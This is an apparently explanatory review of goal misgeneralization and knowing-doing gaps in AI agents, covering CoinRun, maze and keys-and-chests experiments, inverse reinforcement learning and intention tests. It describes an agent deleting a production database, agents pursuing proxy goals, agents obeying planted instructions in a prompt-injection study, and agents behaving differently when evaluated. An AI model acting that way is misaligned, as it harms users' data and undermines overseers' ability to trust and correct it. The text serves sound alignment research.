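# Goal mismatch and knowing-doing gaps in AI agents

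## Two kinds of failure and why they look alike

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to choose what to do next. Two kinds of agent failure are easy to confuse. In a goal mismatch, the agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers or its user intended. In an execution failure, the agent has the right goal and the knowledge it needs but does not take the right action. Researchers who suspect an execution failure have usually observed a knowing-doing gap, which is a difference between the action an agent can identify as right and the action it takes. The term does not specify a cause, and a goal mismatch can produce the same gap.

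*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to fix a server running out of storage and issues a command that deletes the production database. Three different failures could lead to the same command and the same damage. The agent may have been missing knowledge, meaning that it misread the situation or did not know which action was right. For example, it may have mistaken the folder for old backups. There may instead have been a goal mismatch, with the agent pursuing something else, such as freeing as much space as possible regardless of what happened to the data. Or the agent may have worked out that the database must stay and issued the command anyway, which would be an execution failure.

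The framework puts the deletion in one of two categories. It is "task drift" if the agent has abandoned the storage problem and now aims to destroy data, and "capability misuse" if the agent is still trying to free space but takes one action that goes far beyond what that goal authorizes. Capability misuse therefore covers both an agent that misread the folder and one that read it correctly and deleted it anyway.

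### The parts of an agent

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that its outputs score better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, that measure is the reward, a number the agent receives for what it does.

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps, for example by choosing moves in a game or calling software tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back. Many of these models write text before they act, which is often called a chain of thought or, more plainly, stated reasoning. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing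 an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from those activations, such as whether a door is open. An intervention is a deliberate change to the agent's text, activations or environment to test whether its action changes.

The intended objective is what the designers or the user want the agent to achieve, and the behavioural objective is the goal that best explains what the agent does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) introduced the two terms for reinforcement learning, where the intended objective is the training reward and the behavioural objective is the reward the agent appears to optimize in a new environment. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues the wrong goal. For example, the paper describes a game-playing agent that runs past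 the coin it was trained to reach.

One agent can fail in both ways. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent whose task is to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent lost its competence, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed its new partner and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. This showed that the agent was still competent but had the goal of following its partner.

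Shah and colleagues set two conditions for goal misgeneralization: the agent must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, would make it do the task well. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming model Codex, calls a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it could have output A. This test, published a year earlier, is stricter on one point, because the model must also be able to distinguish situations in which users want A from those in which they want B. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

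A failure counts as goal mismatch only if the model can tell what the user wants, so misunderstanding the user is a different failure. People who label failures from logs do not always separate the two. The taxonomy in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a category for agents that pursue the wrong objective because they misunderstood the user. Under the Codex test, such an agent lacks knowledge about the request, and a clearer request might be enough to fix the failure. Another category, for agents that have the correct goal and enough information but skip required steps, is close to execution failure.

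### What "the agent knows" can mean

Saying that an agent knew better can mean that it gives the right answer when asked, that a probe can read the answer from its activations, or that the information guides what it does. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly divide evidence into behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels, which they illustrate with a standard psychological test. In the test, Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, someone moves it to the green one while he is away, and the person taking the test has to say where he will look for it.

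A model that answers "blue" may be tracking Maxi's belief, or its training data may have included the test and its solution. A probe that can decode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is, gives better evidence. However, a powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself, and a model may encode information that it never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses the encoded belief by changing it from blue to green. If the model then answers "green", the representation is likely to be part of what produces the answer. Such evidence is scarce, partly because it requires access to the model's weights, and van Duijn and colleagues found hardly any for language models acting as agents.

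The storage agent could know about the database in one of these senses and not in another. Asked in a separate conversation, it might readily say that the folder holds production data. That would show that it can recall the fact when asked directly, but not that it used the fact when it wrote the command. Failing a test is also only weak evidence that a model lacks a capacity. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow from cognitive science the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A model may have the capacity and still fail a test because of the prompt format.

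A similar distinction applies to goals. A model can represent the intended objective as a fact about the user without adopting it as its own goal, just as a salesman can know exactly what a customer needs while selling him something else. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) reject the assumption that a highly capable model would understand what its developers want and therefore adopt it. They argue that the training algorithm, rather than the model, selects the model's goals. It selects for good training scores and for properties such as simplicity, which an undesirable goal may also have. An accurate summary of the user's wishes is therefore evidence of what the model knows, but only weak evidence of what drives its actions.

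A behavioural objective need not correspond to anything inside the agent. Shah and colleagues say that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Ngo and colleagues are interested in a stronger case, in which an agent consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. They leave open how far existing networks do this.

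### The knowing-doing gap and its possible causes

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" entered work on language models in late 2024. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024), a benchmark of language models playing games, used it for models that take actions whose bad consequences they can name. A month later, *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo et al., 2024) credited BALROG with the observation and connected it to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's older distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. *LMAct* also gave another possible explanation, that the models might have the ability but misunderstand the task when given only a short prompt.

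Later uses of the phrase "knowing-doing gap" have tended to include an explanation of the gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) defines it as a state in which models know what to do but are incapable of doing it, which is an execution failure. An agent that knows what the user wants but pursues a different goal would show the same difference between answer and action, even though it is capable of doing what the user wants.

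In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a decision into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. A fault in any of these can lead to the same bad move. Researchers therefore can't locate the fault by counting bad moves, and have to measure something besides the action.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested eighteen systems that choose the next action from a supplied list, nearly all without writing any reasoning first. For each situation, the researchers asked separately for the next action and for facts the agent had already seen, such as whether its last action had succeeded or what it was carrying. In the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question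 correctly. When one of these six systems got at least one fact wrong, it still chose a correct action 62–70% of the time.

Most of those errors, then, were not failures to read the measured facts. Whether they were failures to decide depends on whether the facts settle the decision, and Li and colleagues give a condition for that. Take a group S of situations that share the same correct answers to the factual questions, and let G(s) be the set of right actions in situation s. The questions are sufficient for the group only if

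$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, if at least one action is right in every situation in the group. Suppose an agent knows that its last move succeeded and that it is holding a key, and the door is to its left in one situation and to its right in another. The answers are the same and the right moves differ, so an agent could answer perfectly and still have no basis for its choice. In a simulated household, telling one of the systems its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no block of facts added more than 5. Some of what looked like bad deciding was, on this evidence, missing knowledge about what to do next. The test also takes the goal as given, and a system that had read everything and was pursuing a different goal would land among the same errors.

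Outcomes are an even poorer guide than actions to whether a system is misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can cause none. If every bad outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, "misalignment" becomes a label for failure in general, and experiments can no longer show that it is absent.

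### Why the diagnosis matters

Different failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Ngo and colleagues argue this using the example of an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in that state. The agent considers possible sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards, and takes the plan with the highest total.

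If the reward model is sound and the transition model is poor, the agent has the right goal but mispredicts what its actions will do, so better predictions should improve its behaviour. If the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions can instead help the agent pursue the wrong goal. For example, the storage agent's reward model might credit every freed gigabyte and include no penalty for lost data. With a crude transition model, the agent may run commands that free very little space, but with an accurate one it can predict that deleting the database frees the most. Ngo and colleagues claim only that this could happen, and their planner has a separate reward model that a designer could inspect. Most language-model agents have no separate reward model, so for them the argument is an intuition about how greater skill might affect behaviour.

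The two failures also differ in how much damage they can do. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. In the sphere environment, the agent that followed the anti-expert earned a heavily negative reward, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

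For an execution failure, it is sensible to try improving the agent's planning skill or tying its action more closely to the conclusion it has already reached. Restating the goal should do little, since the agent already has it. If the agent lacks knowledge, the fix should address the information that reaches it. Li and colleagues suggest looking at how the system represents the situation and how much of the history it can take in.

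Some evidence suggests that greater general capability will not fix all of these failures. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared how well models identify the task a user has in mind. On shopping tasks that all the models could perform, they varied widely in how well they identified the task the user wanted. On two harder benchmarks, one of professional work and one of command-line tasks, capability accounted for 43% and 50% of the differences between models, and a component unrelated to capability accounted for 39% on both. Statistical support for that component was borderline on the professional tasks. Because these results describe differences between models, they cannot be used to classify a single failure. They also concern only how well a model identifies the goal, which it may do well without that goal driving its behavior.

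### Two borderline cases

Some agents fit more than one description even when we know a lot about them. Suppose an agent takes one point now and loses ten points later as a result. It has planned badly if its goal is the highest total, but if its goal is only the next reward, it has achieved that goal and the problem is the goal itself. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* describes language models that compute the best option in a simple gambling task and then settle for the best one they have already tried, which raises the same question of which description fits.

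Shah and colleagues treat one such case as goal misgeneralization. Their agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was still unskilled, the forest stayed nearly full, so chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared the forest and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less. A goal of chopping as fast as possible explains this well, but missing knowledge might too, since the agent had seldom seen a sparse forest and may not have learned that scarce trees grow back slowly. One way to test this would be to give the agent a calculation of how chopping now affects later reward. It should chop less if it had only lacked that knowledge, and carry on as before if it cared only about the next reward.

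The other borderline case is an agent whose instructions conflict. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents by planting extra text in the material they came across. In one task, the agent had to recover missing database records. The planted text contained a useful hint about where the records were and an unrelated request to save the system's kernel version to a file. Three leading agents all used the hint. Only Claude Opus 4.7 declined to write the file, on the grounds that the request had not come from the user, while the other two wrote it. This kind of over-compliance was more common in the study than abandoning the user's task.

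If the intended objective is what the user asked for, the extra file departs from it. But the two agents may have been trying to follow instructions, as their designers intended, and mistaken whose instruction this was. When two people with equal authority ask for incompatible things, there may be no single intended objective. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the fact. An investigator who decides what the agent was supposed to do only after seeing what it did can classify almost any of these cases as a goal mismatch.

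## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

An investigator who fixes the intended objective in advance still has to work out the behavioural objective, usually by watching the agent. Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their two motivations: modelling how people and animals learn, and obtaining a reward from which to train a machine. The machine could instead copy an expert's actions, but a reward is often a much shorter description than a list of what to do in every situation, and it can carry over to situations the expert never met.

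The simplest methods assume that the expert acts optimally. They look for a reward R(s, a), for taking action a in state s, under which no other policy would earn more than the observed one. Many rewards meet this condition. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward does not change how policies rank. It matters more when two different goals lead to the same actions. For example, if the coin is always at the end of the level, reaching the coin and reaching the end require the same actions. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can distinguish such goals.

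Real agents make mistakes, and the usual allowance for them is to assume

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)\big),$$

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. On this assumption costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and an occasional slip does little harm to the inference. A mistake that recurs does a lot of harm. If someone leaves home too late for the train every morning, the method will conclude that he likes missing it. A repeated execution failure would look like a preference in the same way.

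### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing how rational the agent is. The paper is about humans, but its argument uses only a policy, so it also applies to AI agents. It splits the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

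If an agent's policy is modelled as the result of a planner pursuing a reward, a goal mismatch means that the planner is competent but the reward is wrong. In an execution failure, the reward is right and the planner is faulty. Missing knowledge also counts as a fault in the planner, because the model has only these two parts. Diagnosing a failure requires inferring both the planner and the reward from the policy.

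Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage: perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the agent does in every state. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy, given a suitable planner. Three pairs are especially easy to build. Define a reward for doing whatever the policy does:

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi(s)=a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

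A greedy planner, written p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Given R_π, it takes the action π(s) in every state. Greed is no handicap here, because the agent collects the maximum at every step, so the planner is fully rational for this reward. Now reverse both parts. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and under −R_π the lowest-scoring action is again π(s). The third planner, p_π, ignores the reward and always returns π, so it can go with a reward of zero everywhere. Hence

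$$p_g(R_\pi) = (-p_g)(-R_\pi) = p_\pi(0) = \pi.$$

Suppose the storage agent deletes the production database whenever the disk fills up. On the first account, the agent wants to do exactly what it does. On the second, it wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice by its own standards. On the third, it wants nothing and follows a fixed habit. Observing the agent for longer cannot show which account is correct, because all three predict the same action in every state.

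The three accounts imply different behaviour if an engineer gives the agent a fully rational planner and leaves its reward unchanged. Under the first account, the agent carries on as before. Under the second, it starts to avoid everything it used to do. Under the third, it has no reason to prefer one action over another.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not reliably rule out the second account, even though that account sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Given the simplest compatible pair, a program needs very little extra code to apply the pair's planner to its reward and obtain π. A few more lines turn π into R_π, or into a planner that always returns π. Each of the three artificial pairs is therefore at most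 slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any of these steps long.

Even if (p, R) is an account of the behaviour that people would find sensible, (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The second pair is only two minus signs longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its exact opposite. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones changes little, because an indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

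Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much more complex than the artificial ones. Their example is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, change what that person will pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this argument as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. If a goal and a planning process really produced the behaviour, a sensible account could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Simplicity might then favour it over the three artificial pairs, but the negated pair would still be almost as short as the sensible account.

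Most people would rule out the negated pair at once by assuming that agents do not systematically work against their own goals. That assumption is sensible, but it does not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and suggest that people share many of them, which would explain why they often agree about what somebody else wants. The follow-up post *preferences as an instinctive stance* compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and goals in order to predict it. Good predictions are not enough to establish what an agent wants, because the rival accounts predict its behaviour equally well.

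### A worked example

Consider an agent that chooses between two options at each step. The known option always pays 0.5. The untried option pays either 0.9, with probability 0.3, or 0.1, and whichever it turns out to be stays fixed. Trying it once yields on average

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34,$$

which is less than 0.5. But the agent also learns something. If the option pays 0.9 the agent can stay with it, and if it pays 0.1 the agent can go back, so each later step is worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 on average. With H steps remaining, trying the option first has an expected total of

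$$0.34 + 0.62\,(H-1).$$

Over 50 steps, that comes to a total reward of 30.72, compared with 25 for never trying. Never trying is the right choice for an agent that values only the next reward, but a mistake for one that values the total.

Varying the number of steps helps separate these readings, which a single run of 50 steps cannot do. With two steps left, trying is worth 0.96 and not trying is worth 1.00. With three left, the values are 1.58 and 1.50. A competent agent that values the total reward should therefore try when three or more steps remain, whereas one that values only the next reward should never try. An agent that values the total but makes occasional random errors should try more often as the number of steps grows, because it loses more reward by not trying.

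This test does not rule out other explanations. The agent may wrongly believe that the untried option pays a new random amount each time, so that it would learn nothing useful from one trial. Or it may know that trying the option is right and still not do it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* describes its models this way. A second test is to tell the agent that the payoff stays fixed and give it both totals.

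| Hypothesis | As the number of steps grows | After hearing the facts and totals |
|---|---|---|
| Values the total and plans correctly | Tries from three steps upwards | No change |
| Values only the next reward | Never tries | Still never tries |
| Values the total but thinks the payoff changes each time | Never tries | Starts trying from three steps upwards |
| Values the total, knows that trying is right, does not act on it | Never tries | Still never tries |

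Together, the two tests can identify missing knowledge, but they can't distinguish a goal mismatch from an execution failure because both predict the same results. A further experiment could let the agent choose a complete 50-step plan for a program to carry out. An agent that values the total reward but fails when acting step by step might choose the plan that includes a trial, while an agent that values only the next reward should choose a plan that begins with the known option. This experiment assumes that the execution failure does not also affect the choice of plan.

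An agent between these extremes might count a reward k steps ahead at 0.7ᵏ of its value. It should then start trying when four steps remain instead of three. So should an agent that counts all rewards equally but puts the chance of a good payoff at 0.22 instead of 0.3. An observer who sees only the change from three steps to four cannot tell whether the agent cares less about the future or is slightly too pessimistic.

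### The intention test

An investigator can test whether an agent acted to bring about a particular outcome, instead of fitting a reward to everything the agent does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes such a test. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the car's destruction was a side effect.

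For an agent following policy π, the formal version looks for an alternative policy π̂ and a set of outcomes Y such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y were still the same as under π. Y must also be minimal. For example, someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, even though none of these reasons would have been enough alone. All three outcomes then belong in Y, but a side effect such as receiving the charity's newsletter does not.

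This version requires knowing the agent's own beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. The investigator guarantees the outcome in the real environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. For the storage agent, the investigator could free the disk space by other means before the agent acts. If the agent then leaves the database alone, freeing space was probably its reason for the deletion. The test would not show whether the agent knew what the folder contained.

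Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version of the definition of intention to Langosco and colleagues' agent, which runs past the coin. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept heading for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so by the same test it intended to get the coin. The experiment fits the definition only loosely, because the definition requires the coin to be guaranteed and a coin in front of the agent is only easy to get.

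The behavioural test gives the same result as the formal one under two conditions. The agent must choose optimally under every change to the environment, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when it gains something by doing so. An agent with an execution failure does not meet the first condition. For example, it might want the coin but be unable to break a habit of running right, and the test would then wrongly indicate that it did not intend to get the coin. The test therefore works best when the investigator already has reason to think the agent is competent.

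Changing a language model's prompt to test its intentions can also give the model new information. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. But the added sentence named the explosive, and GPT-4 may have first complied because it lacked knowledge of what the text was about. Or it may have recognized the subject all along, and the explicit mention may have changed which goal took priority, from being helpful to avoiding harm.

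### Whether the goal is inside the agent at all

All of this assumes that the agent has a goal for an investigator to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals are always properties of the agent alone. They describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but knows only that it is searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut may head for the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. Such an agent's goal depends partly on its environment, so a complete reading of its internal states could miss part of the goal.

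They also point out that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and an observer can always add another condition to the goal. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

Their experiment adds less than their argument. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This suggests that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, but it does not show that a probe would fail to find goal information in a single network's activations.

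The best reply, which Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept, is that attributing goals can be useful without being objective, provided that researchers state their assumptions. For example, an experimenter can replace the cheese with a yellow block and see whether the mouse still comes. If it does, "seeks yellow things" predicts its behaviour better than "seeks cheese", wherever the goal is located. The objection does limit how precisely anyone can specify a goal. Two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every situation tested remain equally good, so researchers have to choose tests for the differences that matter.

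Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study agents in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. This may reveal dangerous behaviour, but because a simulation only produces more behaviour, researchers would still need assumptions about the agent to decide whether a failure came from its goal or its planning.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

Varied environments help most when the agent is competent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much they help when an agent maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where researchers observe it. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Suppose doctors start using it for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the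 world fit all the earlier data exactly, but the first treatment works better for these patients in one model and the second works better in the other. Researchers don't know which model guides the system, so they cannot predict its next choice from its past behaviour, even though they know its goal.

Bellot and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as limits on the preference gap, which is the system's estimate of the difference in expected utility between two treatments, on a scale from −1 to 1. To rule out a treatment, an observer must show that the gap in favour of the other is above zero. In the example, the data guarantee only that the gap is at least −0.4 in one direction and −0.8 in the other, so neither treatment can be ruled out. Observing the system in more environments narrows the range of possible gaps. Goal mismatch widens the range, because the system may be pursuing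 its own proxy for health. If the proxy is good at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the lower limits fall to −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumed link between the proxy and the outcome, both fall to −1, and past behaviour gives no information about the next choice.

Varied tests also lose their value if the agent can recognize them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the agent's policy does not depend on how researchers collect the data. An agent that behaves differently under evaluation violates this assumption, and the results of a finite number of tests may then fit several goals equally well.

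An observer can model the agent's errors instead of assuming that it acts optimally. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns from demonstrations how an agent behaves under each candidate goal, including its systematic mistakes. It then scores a new, partly completed sequence of actions against each learned pattern. If earlier demonstrations showed how the late traveller behaves when he wants to catch his train, this method would avoid inferring that he wants to miss it. However, someone has to know which goal the agent had during those demonstrations. A researcher can give a language-model agent a goal in its instructions, but treating the resulting behaviour as a demonstration of that goal assumes that the agent adopted it, which is often the point in dispute.

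Examining an agent's internals is another way to distinguish between explanations that predict the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which Alice has strong cards, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but a reader can tell from the code that the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning. A neural network has no such labels, so researchers have to establish what its activations represent before using them to identify a goal.

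## Game-playing agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Video games make it easier to work out what an agent is pursuing, because researchers know the reward exactly and can change one feature of a level at a time. Langosco and colleagues used them to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning for the first time. They adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents cannot succeed by memorizing a few. The agents saw only the screen's pixels, and most trained on 100,000 levels. In each game, the researchers then separated the reward from a feature that had been linked to it throughout training.

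### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

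A low score alone would not have shown that the agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal, since an agent that dies early also misses the coin. The researchers therefore counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end, and a goal failure when it reached the end without the coin. They measured capability failures on levels like those used in training and goal failures on levels with a randomly placed coin, so the two rates come from different episodes. But each goal failure is also evidence of skill, because the agent had to survive the level to reach the end.

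An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents that always trained with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident.

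Goal failures became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more randomization helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. The reward was correct all along, but in the original training levels, running to the end and fetching the coin always earned the same reward.

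### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When they instead trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on the corner, though it was now an imperfect guide, until the region was quite large.

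In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn because the agent could make progress on it more often. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen, which looks more like misreading the screen than pursuing a goal of collecting keys.

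A second maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. The researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. If the designers wanted it to collect lines, this was goal misgeneralization.

The game shrinks its image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made the line disappear in about half of 100 sampled levels and the gem in about a fifth. An agent cannot reject a red line that is missing from its input, so some of the 89% may reflect missing knowledge.

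The researchers rebuilt the maze so that the yellow gem and the red line were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation is that the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Given a yellow gem and a green line, an agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the red channel would go to the gem, since the green line contains no red. An agent that had learned through the green channel could detect both objects and might choose the line. In mazes with a black background, an agent's preference between green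 and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much unexplained. Agents trained to reach red lines, which appear in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not say why.

It may therefore be wrong to say that these agents learned to prefer colour to shape, even where that description predicts their choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in other mazes. Their agents learned to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, and shape usually guided their later choices more than colour did. The two studies used different mazes, objects and image sizes, so neither supports a general rule about which feature an agent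 will pick.

Brown and Young also trained agents on two objects in succession. Features of the first object still attracted an agent after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. Someone who knew only the agent's most recent task would therefore miss part of what it pursues. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. The patterns across their 108 agents are more reliable than the results for any one agent, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preference.

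### How a wrong goal survives training

Two percent was enough in CoinRun, but other games need more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how a wrong goal can survive when such levels are rare. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy, such as reaching the corner, in a way that costs it reward under the intended goal. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the total reward on each level to between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most

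$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha.$$

Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, it can stop at a policy that always pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which acceptable policy training produces depends on the network and the algorithm.

The researchers built small grid versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests, and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In a third game, where the mouse could learn to look for a dish instead of the cheese that usually sat on it, about 1% was enough to prevent this. To check that the agents were not simply incompetent, the researchers also scored them on the proxy goal. The agents earned high reward on ordinary levels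 and high proxy scores on distinguishing ones.

The change from one goal to the other was gradual. The researchers tested individual agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 positions. Agents that had trained on more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more of these positions. Whether such an agent pursues the cheese can therefore depend on where the cheese is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward on a level and what the current policy π earns there:

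$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

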